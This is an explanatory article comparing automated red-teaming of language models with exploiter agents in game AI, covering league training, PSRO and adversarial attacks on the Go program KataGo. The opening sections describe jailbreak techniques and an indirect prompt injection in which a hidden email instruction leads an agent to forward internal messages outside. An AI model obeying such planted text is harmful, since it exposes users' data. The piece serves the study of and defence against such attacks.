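# Population-based exploiter agents as a model for automated red-teaming of language models

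## What is automated red-teaming, and what is an exploiter agent?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. For a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the attacks are mostly text, and a failure is a response that the developer tried to train out of the model. People first wrote these attacks by hand, and many still do, but their time is expensive. In automated red-teaming, a program writes the attacks. The program is often a second language model, an approach that Perez and colleagues described in 2022.

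Game-playing AI has a similar tool, the exploiter agent, which learns to beat a particular opponent or group of opponents and isn't expected to play well against anyone else. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, exploiters are training partners that expose the main player's flaws. Other researchers have used the same idea to beat very strong Go programs. How much of this applies to language models depends on how closely the two situations match, and comparing them requires some terms from both fields.

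### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, and their prompt gets the model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), which describes OpenAI's automated red-teamer, lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the usual methods.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When a user asks an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The user is the victim, and the attacker can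 send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

In a direct prompt injection, a user's message tries to override the developer's standing instructions, which the user has no authority to change. The indirect form places the attack in data that the agent reads. The *Technical Blog* of CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this agent hijacking and treats it as a new case of an old weakness in computer security. The agent receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as one input, with no firm boundary between the text it should obey and the text it should only read.

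### Attacker, defender and judge

In automated red-teaming, an attacker writes attacks against a model, called the defender, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. In the OpenAI system, the attacker drafts an attack in a file and sends it to the defender through a software tool, which returns the defender's response and feedback from judge models. The attacker then edits the file and tries again until it settles on a version or runs out of time. Only the final version counts.

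*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the open-source toolkit HackAgent ran four families of automated jailbreak against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. A separate check then re-examined every apparent success.

The second check is there because judges make mistakes, sometimes large ones. A judge can be a person, a list of phrases to search for, or another language model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models and compared several judges. One judge searched each response for standard refusal phrases and recorded a success if it found none. Another was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. One attack translated each request into four languages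 that are scarce in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which gave it four tries per request. The phrase search counted it as successful in 96.0% of 150 cases, and the language model in 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 were the request itself, translated back into English, so an attacker trained on the phrase search's results would learn to produce mistranslations.

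Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison between two defenders. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%.

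### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack works. Counting by attempt can give a very different figure from counting by test case. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, which had its reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards. The attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios (17.5%).

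Published figures for jailbreaks mostly count test cases, and many of them score a case as broken if any one of several tries gets through. The rate then climbs with the number of tries even when the attack gets no better. If each try works with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 1% this gives about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The larger number comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues took apart. A published study had reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but its method drew 392 responses to each request and the rival drew one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak at all, 50 times each and at a setting that makes responses more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the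 requests. (Some of those requests were mild enough that answering them broke no sensible rule, so the 83% is partly a fault of the test set.)

The number of tries each attack gets can also change which one looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Against the model Vicuna, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the story method on 32% when rewriting could draw up to 25 responses and the story method only one. When each could draw at most five, rewriting succeeded on 16% and the story method on 66%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

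Real tries are not fully independent, so measured success rates can differ from the formula's predictions. On a set of prompt injections from the red-teaming company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeds against Claude Opus 5 with probability 0.4% in one try, 3.6% in ten and 4.8% in fifteen. The formula predicts a similar 3.9% for ten tries and 5.8% for fifteen. The difference is larger in a test by CAISI, whose staff ran five hijacking tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average success rose from 57% on a single try to 80% over 25. If every case had been equally vulnerable, 25 tries would have broken practically all of them, but a fifth remained unbroken. The weakness was therefore concentrated in some cases and nearly absent from others. An exploiter's job is to find the weak cases, which an average does not identify.

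### Reinforcement learning

Exploiters learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. After one or more actions, it receives a number called the reward, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, so the agent doesn't need to be shown correct moves. IBM's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in 1992 by playing against versions of itself, a method called self-play. For a language model that writes attacks, the action is the text and the reward depends on the judge's verdict. An agent that never earns any reward has nothing to learn from.

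### Best responses and exploitability

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The best response to a strategy is the strategy that does best against it, assuming it stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by being the only one to switch. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same expected result, called the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that much on average against any opponent.

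Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. Following Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write v* for the value of the game and v(π, b) for the average result of strategy π against its best response b. The shortfall is

v* − v(π, b)

For example, if a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses at random, with a 50% chance of rock, 30% of paper and 20% of scissors, and faces three opponents, each of whom always makes the same move.

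| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

Always playing paper is the best response. Mixing the three moves cannot improve on it, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the payoffs in the last column. The player therefore loses 0.3 points a round to the best opponent, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.3. Timbers and colleagues average the shortfall over both player positions, which gives the same answer here because the positions are identical. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, and two such players are in Nash equilibrium.

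Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. No ranking or single skill rating for each of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors can match all three results. This is why self-play can cycle. In DeepMind's example, an agent that favours rock learns to play paper to beat its old self, then scissors, then rock again.

More complicated games contain such cycles too. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argue that strategies in these games differ in general skill and also in style, with styles countering one another in cycles that shrink towards the highest skill levels. *JiangJun* (2023) reports this pattern in data from real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

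### What an exploiter is for

Suppose the 50/30/20 player enters a pool of ten opponents, nine of whom always play scissors and one of whom always plays paper. It gains 0.2 a round against each of the nine and loses 0.3 a round against the other, for an average of +0.15. An average win rate depends on which opponents are in the pool, so the player looks good here despite its weakness against paper. Its average would fall if paper players became more common.

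In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested several poker programs, including the ones that finished second and third in that year's computer poker competition. All were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses 0.75 big blinds a hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while some of the programs lost more than 3 big blinds a hand to an opponent that targeted their weaknesses.

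A stronger all-round opponent does not reliably uncover such weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. They saw the same in Leduc poker, a small version of poker, where a near-equilibrium program won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak learned agent. An exploiter tries to win the rest, and it can be a poor player against other opponents. Always playing paper is the best way to exploit the 50/30/20 strategy, but it loses every round to someone who always plays scissors.

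Large games have too many decision points for anyone to calculate the best response exactly. Two-player no-limit poker has around 10^160. Timbers and colleagues therefore hold one player's policy fixed and train an exploiter against that policy, which turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a single learner. The exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win. An exploiter's failure shows much less, because the policy may be sound or the exploiter may have missed a flaw. In chess, their exploiter learned to beat a version of a program saved early in its training but not later versions. They suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from.

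The effort an exploiter needs is also worth recording. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable in the formal sense, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues propose distinguishing them by how much training an exploiter needs to learn to beat each one. In red-teaming, the number of tries behind an attack success rate gives a similar measure of effort.

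The analogy treats the attacker as the exploiter and the defender as the player being exploited. A defender whose training has stopped is a fixed opponent, and an attacker that learns against it is searching for a best response. The success rate of a standard list of attacks corresponds to a win rate against familiar opponents. Exploitability corresponds to the success rate of the best attack that anyone could find within the allowed number of tries. Developers would most like to know this figure, but they can only bound it from below. The rewards match less closely, because the rules of poker determine who won, while red-teaming relies on a fallible judge.

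## How do exploiters work in league training?

Self-play relies on the assumption that whatever beats an agent's latest version also beats the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe the games in which this assumption is safe. In a transitive game, every agent v has a rating f(v), and its result against another agent w is the difference between their ratings:

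φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

An agent that raises its rating does better against every opponent. Self-play also supplies opponents of about the right strength, which matters because an agent that wins nearly every game learns almost nothing from another win.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. An agent can therefore beat its predecessor at every step and still end up where it started. League training tries to prevent this by controlling which opponents each agent meets.

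### Fictitious play

One remedy is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown published in 1951. It keeps every earlier strategy and makes each new one a best response to an equal mixture of them. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the process starts with rock. The best response is paper, so the record holds one rock and one paper. Paper is also the best response to an even mix of those two, since it wins half the rounds and ties the rest. Scissors does as well as paper only once the record holds one rock and two papers. Each move's share of the record approaches a third, but the process keeps producing moves it already has. If each strategy were a neural network, every repeat would require another round of training.

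### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more selective method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. (An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response.) It repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
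2. Solve the table as a small game in which a player's only choice is which policy to use. The solution is a mixture that gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture. The opponents don't change during this step, so the new policy approximates a best response to the mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and return to the first step.

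Several older methods differ from PSRO only in the solver used in the second step. Fictitious play uses a solver that weights all past policies equally. A solver that always picks the latest policy produces a chain of best responses, which can cycle. The double oracle algorithm uses a solver that finds a Nash equilibrium. The following example runs PSRO with that solver on rock-paper-scissors, starting from a population that holds only rock.

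| Pass | Population | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Its average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | No move gains anything | 0 |

In the second pass, rock looks useless because paper beats it and the equilibrium gives it no weight. A method that discarded rock would add scissors, settle on always playing scissors, and then have to train rock again from scratch. The main reason for keeping old agents is that, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle the population has not yet completed.

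Rock-paper-scissors is also a worst case, because PSRO had to find every strategy in the game. Larger games have far too many strategies for that, and each pass takes a lot of computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing the games needed to fill in the payoff table as the method's main use of computation. The equilibrium can also give zero weight to much of the population, and a policy trained only against the rest may play badly against other opponents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every policy a small minimum share of the games. The theory mostly covers two-player zero-sum games, and *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that the theory's guarantees do not hold beyond them.

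### The three roles in AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy their opponent's buildings, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player picks one of three races with different units, Terran, Protoss or Zerg. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play all three. AlphaStar's training league is related to PSRO, but twelve agents learn at the same time and the rule for choosing an agent's opponents depends on its role.

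All twelve agents began as networks trained to imitate human play. As they learned, the league regularly saved frozen copies of them, called players, and had almost 900 after 44 days.

| Role | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | Current main agents, 35% of games; all past players, 50%; past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters, 15% | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
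| Main exploiter (one per race) | Current main agents, or their past copies if it is struggling | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
| League exploiter (two per race) | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each save |

League training uses exploiters to improve the main agents, which are its final product. When a main exploiter finds an attack that works, a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league, and the main agents keep playing against that copy until they learn to beat it. Meanwhile, the original exploiter is reset to the imitation network and starts looking for another weakness. DeepMind uses these resets to make the exploiters' strategies more diverse.

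A newly reset exploiter may win too rarely against a strong main agent to learn much. If a main exploiter's chance of winning is below 20%, the league can match it with earlier copies of the main agents, which are easier to beat.

League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat, including past exploiters. No main exploiter trains against them, so their play can have obvious weaknesses. But the main agents have to do well against every agent the league has saved, and the 15% share in the table goes to old opponents they can no longer beat.

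### How the league chooses opponents

Fictitious play would choose among past players at random. In a league of 900, a newly discovered exploit would then appear in about 0.1% of those games, and most of the rest would be against players that the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues use prioritised fictitious self-play instead. If x(B) is agent A's probability of beating player B, the chance of drawing B as the next opponent is

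f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C))

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that A tends to lose to. With p = 2 and win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 against three opponents, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives the shares in the third column.

| A's win rate against the opponent | Share with equal weights | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
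|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

An opponent that A always beats gets no games, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. This pushes the agent to improve its worst results, whereas equal weights reward a high average. The last column shows the weighting for main exploiters and struggling main agents, which favours evenly matched opponents because an agent can waste games on players far above its level.

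### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each role by training leagues with and without it. To save computing, they used shorter training runs on one map, with only Protoss against Protoss. They rated the main agents on the Elo scale, where a larger gap in rating means the higher-rated agent is more likely to win. They also measured relative population performance, the expected result between two populations when each plays its equilibrium mixture of agents. A low score means that the league as a whole is easy to exploit.

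| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped on both measures. The Elo test may overstate their benefit somewhat, because its opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, and agents that had trained with league exploiters were probably better prepared to face them.

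Another experiment left the exploiters out and varied how main agents chose their opponents.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version (average over training) |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equal weights | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced a strong agent that lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Also training against past versions removed most of this forgetting without weakening the agent.

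Human data made a bigger difference than any of these choices. The agent rated 1,540 started by imitating human games, and training then rewarded it for following human strategies and penalized it for straying too far from human play. An agent trained without any human data was rated 149.

In the full league, the main agents largely avoided rock-paper-scissors cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted a cycle only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Among the Protoss players, they found about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official European server. Those matches were anonymous, however, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist someone who played it repeatedly and looked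 for weaknesses.

### How large and varied a population must be

Adding agents to a population helps only if they change the results. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors, which enlarges the payoff table but gives the population no new abilities. They want differences in behaviour that lead to different outcomes, which they call effective diversity, and they exclude agents that merely lose in new ways. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) combines measures of how differently agents act and how differently they fare against opponents.

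Balduzzi and colleagues also tested a version of PSRO that encourages agents to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses. In two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, it produced stronger populations than PSRO with an ordinary Nash solver, and both did far better than self-play. The results suggest that specialists with obvious weaknesses can be useful to a population, which is also the reasoning behind exploiters.

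*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* uses a simplified model to explain why population size matters. In the model, strategies fall into levels. Every strategy beats everything on the levels below it, and cycles occur only within a level. If rock, paper and scissors make up one level and the population contains all three, no move on that level beats the whole population, so any new agent that does must come from a higher level. If the population held only paper, scissors would beat all of it despite being on the same level.

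In this model, progress is certain if the population is at least as large as the widest level it still has to climb through. Nobody can calculate that width for a large game without searching all of it, and the width can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Cycles this long should involve mostly weak play, though, so an agent that starts from human games skips many of the widest levels. This fits the large effect of human data on AlphaStar.

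The researchers then simulated learning on about 1,000 ready-made agents for each of several real games. At each step, they replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same agents. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost all runs reached the strongest agents. In an artificial game made up only of cycles, no population was large enough, while in a purely transitive game a single agent was enough. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) ran a similar simulation on data from human chess games, and training converged with a population of 50 or more. These figures come from choosing among a fixed set of strategies, so they don't show how many agents a league needs when it must also discover the strategies.

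### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but the exploiters may have become too weak to find the remaining flaws. Later attempts to build leagues with less computing power support the second explanation, at least for those leagues.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the AlphaStar league at Tencent for Zerg players on one map, processing training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. In several attempts with the standard roles, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few kinds of unit. Part of the problem was that the exploiters were periodically reset. Giving them as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters would have taken more than ten days per cycle, but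 with fewer steps they could hardly catch up with a main agent that was never reset.

Han and colleagues responded with three new kinds of exploiter:

- A specific exploiter starts from a network trained on human games that feature one particular unit or strategy. They prepared six such networks.
- An evolutionary exploiter continues from whichever of its predecessors does best against the main agent.
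- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from a predecessor that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, so that it is behind but still competitive. If there is none, it starts again.

If the evolutionary exploiter's training periods were too short, it kept adding strong players with much the same strategy, which disrupted the main agent's learning. The final league used adaptive exploiters with several different starting points. In week-long comparisons, the new roles produced more varied exploiters and stronger main agents than the standard ones. After 57 days, the final agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players, although other changes to the training also contributed.

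Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found that exploiters also became less effective in their reconstruction of AlphaStar. They suspected that searching the whole range of strategies became too hard once the main agents were strong. Their system, ROA-Star, therefore gives some exploiters a summary of a human strategy as an explicit goal, including the order in which to build structures and units. The goal stays the same until the exploiter's next reset.

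Some of these exploiters use strategies that the main agent already wins with often. They start from the main agent's network and refine the details of combat. Others use strategies that the main agent carries out poorly, and are meant to expose weaknesses in overall strategy. They start from the imitation network and earn a reward for each correct step in the build order until the first mistake.

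Huang and colleagues trained both leagues for ten days with equal computing power, then tested the main agents against every saved model from both. The reconstructed AlphaStar agent won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star's agent won 84.1% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. Some of the gain came from a separate addition that helps agents predict what an opponent is building. Still, the 1% figure shows that an agent can be extremely vulnerable after the exploiters in its own league have become ineffective.

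People found weaknesses in the original AlphaStar too. Huang and colleagues point to published games in which Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers. DeepMind's robustness tests had included a cannon rush. To give people time to adapt, Huang and colleagues had three professionals each play 20 games against ROA-Star after it had trained for 50 days. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they experimented, and it finished with 10, 12 and 10 wins against them.

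Another way to help exploiters is to give them more feedback. An exploiter that receives a reward only at the end of a game cannot easily tell which of its moves mattered. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the fact that the main agent constantly estimates its own prospects. In a zero-sum game, a position that looks bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter. The exploiter's reward for an action that does not end the game is therefore roughly

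r − αγ max Q

where r is the ordinary reward, max Q is the main agent's estimate of its best available action in the next position, γ slightly discounts future rewards and α sets how much the estimate counts. The researchers keep α small because the estimate can be wrong. In the game Connect 4, an exploiter that relied on an inaccurate estimate alone failed to learn.

They tested the method in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game, in a league of main agents and main exploiters. In each of three 24-hour runs, the new exploiter reached an 85% win rate against 11 successive main agents. Exploiters with hand-designed rewards for landing or avoiding blows reached that rate against nine at most, and plain exploiters, which had only the win-or-lose reward, reached it against fewer. Over 100 hours, the new exploiter reached it against 16 main agents and the plain one against 13. Having more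 exploiters also seems to have produced better main agents. The best main agent trained with the new method won 80% of 1,000 duels against the best one trained with plain exploiters.

### League-trained agents can still be exploited

Facing a new exploiter trained to beat it is a harder test for an agent than playing another league's main agent. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the harder test in *FightLadder*, using *Street Fighter II* with the same character on both sides. They trained agents with several methods, froze the highest-rated agent from each method, and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and on the right of the screen.

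| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate against the agent (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two independent learners | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Practice against the built-in opponent only | not reported | 99% / 99% |

League training and PSRO produced the highest-rated agents, but a dedicated exploiter beat them almost as easily as it beat the other agents. The league used about 14 times as many training steps as the pair of independent learners and was no harder to exploit, given the variation between runs. Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing low kicks.

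These leagues were small and had no human games to learn from, while league size and human games both mattered a great deal in StarCraft. The test also froze a single agent from each population, but in a game with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, a mixture of agents can be much harder to exploit than any one of its members.

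## What did adversarial policies show about superhuman Go programs?

The *Street Fighter* agents that lost to dedicated exploiters also lost to ordinary human players, so their weaknesses may have come from a lack of skill. Go is a better test because its best programs are far stronger than any human. Researchers attacked these programs with a method first used on simulated robots.

### Adversarial policies in simulated robot games

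An adversarial policy is one trained to exploit a particular opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) started with humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. They froze each robot's network and trained an adversary against it for less than 3% as many steps as the robot had received. The adversary could respond to the robot's movements but had no access to its network.

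In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, although it did much worse than before against the ordinary one. The adversarial blocker therefore won by influencing what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses immediately. The adversarial sumo robot knelt in the middle of the ring, which worked well against one opponent but worse than ordinary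 play against two others.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new blocker won at least as often as the first originally had, by lying down and tripping the runner. They saw some progress in this, because the new blocker had to interfere physically.

### How the attacker trained against KataGo

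In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program normally runs a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman above 128 visits.

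The attacker learned with much the same algorithm as KataGo, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. Unlike AlphaStar's main agents, this copy could not adapt to its exploiter. The attacker had grey-box access, meaning that it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output but could not see the network's weights. When a Go program searches, it normally predicts its opponent's replies by assuming that the opponent plays as it does, but the attacker used KataGo's network to predict them.

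A new attacker with random weights would lose nearly every game against full-strength KataGo and earn no reward. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win. The attacker could also learn from defeats, because KataGo's algorithm trains the network to predict other things about each game, such as which player will own each point on the board.

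### The pass attack

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Players score for the area they control. They may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends after two passes in a row.

The first successful attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that such stones were doomed and remove them before counting. The automatic scoring in these games doesn't remove them, and an area that still contains enemy stones scores no points. KataGo should have captured the stray stones, but it passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won with its corner. Averaged over 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points after KataGo's last move, but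 KataGo lost by 86.

This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. With a small amount of search, eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard version of the attack.

KataGo had trained on the scoring rules under which it lost, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional human-style features. Both facts count against the suspicion some people had that it was just passing early, as a polite human would.

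The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The pass attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, which the patched KataGo could not do. Another attacker learned to set up these positions and consistently beat the patched version, though it lost to the original.

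### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a different attack, which also worked without the patch:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, sometimes over more than a hundred moves.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

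KataGo often has many chances to save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside it. In one game the researchers analysed, it could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Yet KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the ring is captured.

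The table shows how the attacker did against the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges rings. The attacker also set deeper traps for opponents that searched more. In a sample of the attacker's wins, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before when it used 10 million. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and found that it still chose a losing move in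 all five when given a billion visits.

The cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the share to 10%. Much of the attacker's training compute went to running KataGo's search, and the attacker played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had.

### Why amateurs beat the attacker

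The cyclic attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and a public version that played over 2,300 games on an online server ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its opening moves are poor, and it gives up much of the board while it sets up the ring. The strategy fails against a human who notices the danger and saves the ring, because that player keeps a large lead.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This cycle includes both a superhuman program and a beginner-level player. In the spinning-top picture of games, however, cycles shrink towards the highest skill levels, so a superhuman program should rarely lose to a beginner.

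People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that the team did not run, the strongest available on the server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. The method also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

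The trained attacker transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are still notable, because the best human players almost never beat either program and the attacker was still predicting replies with KataGo's network. Other people have beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with cyclic attacks. The programs therefore share a weakness, but the attacker's way of exploiting it was partly specific to KataGo. Attacks can transfer poorly even between versions of the same program. As the pass attacker specialised in beating the newest KataGo, its win rate against an older and weaker version fell to around 22%.

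### Patching KataGo against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, began adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them. He hand-picked positions in which a cyclic attack was under way and started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, and it lost all 50 test games against the May 2023 version, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

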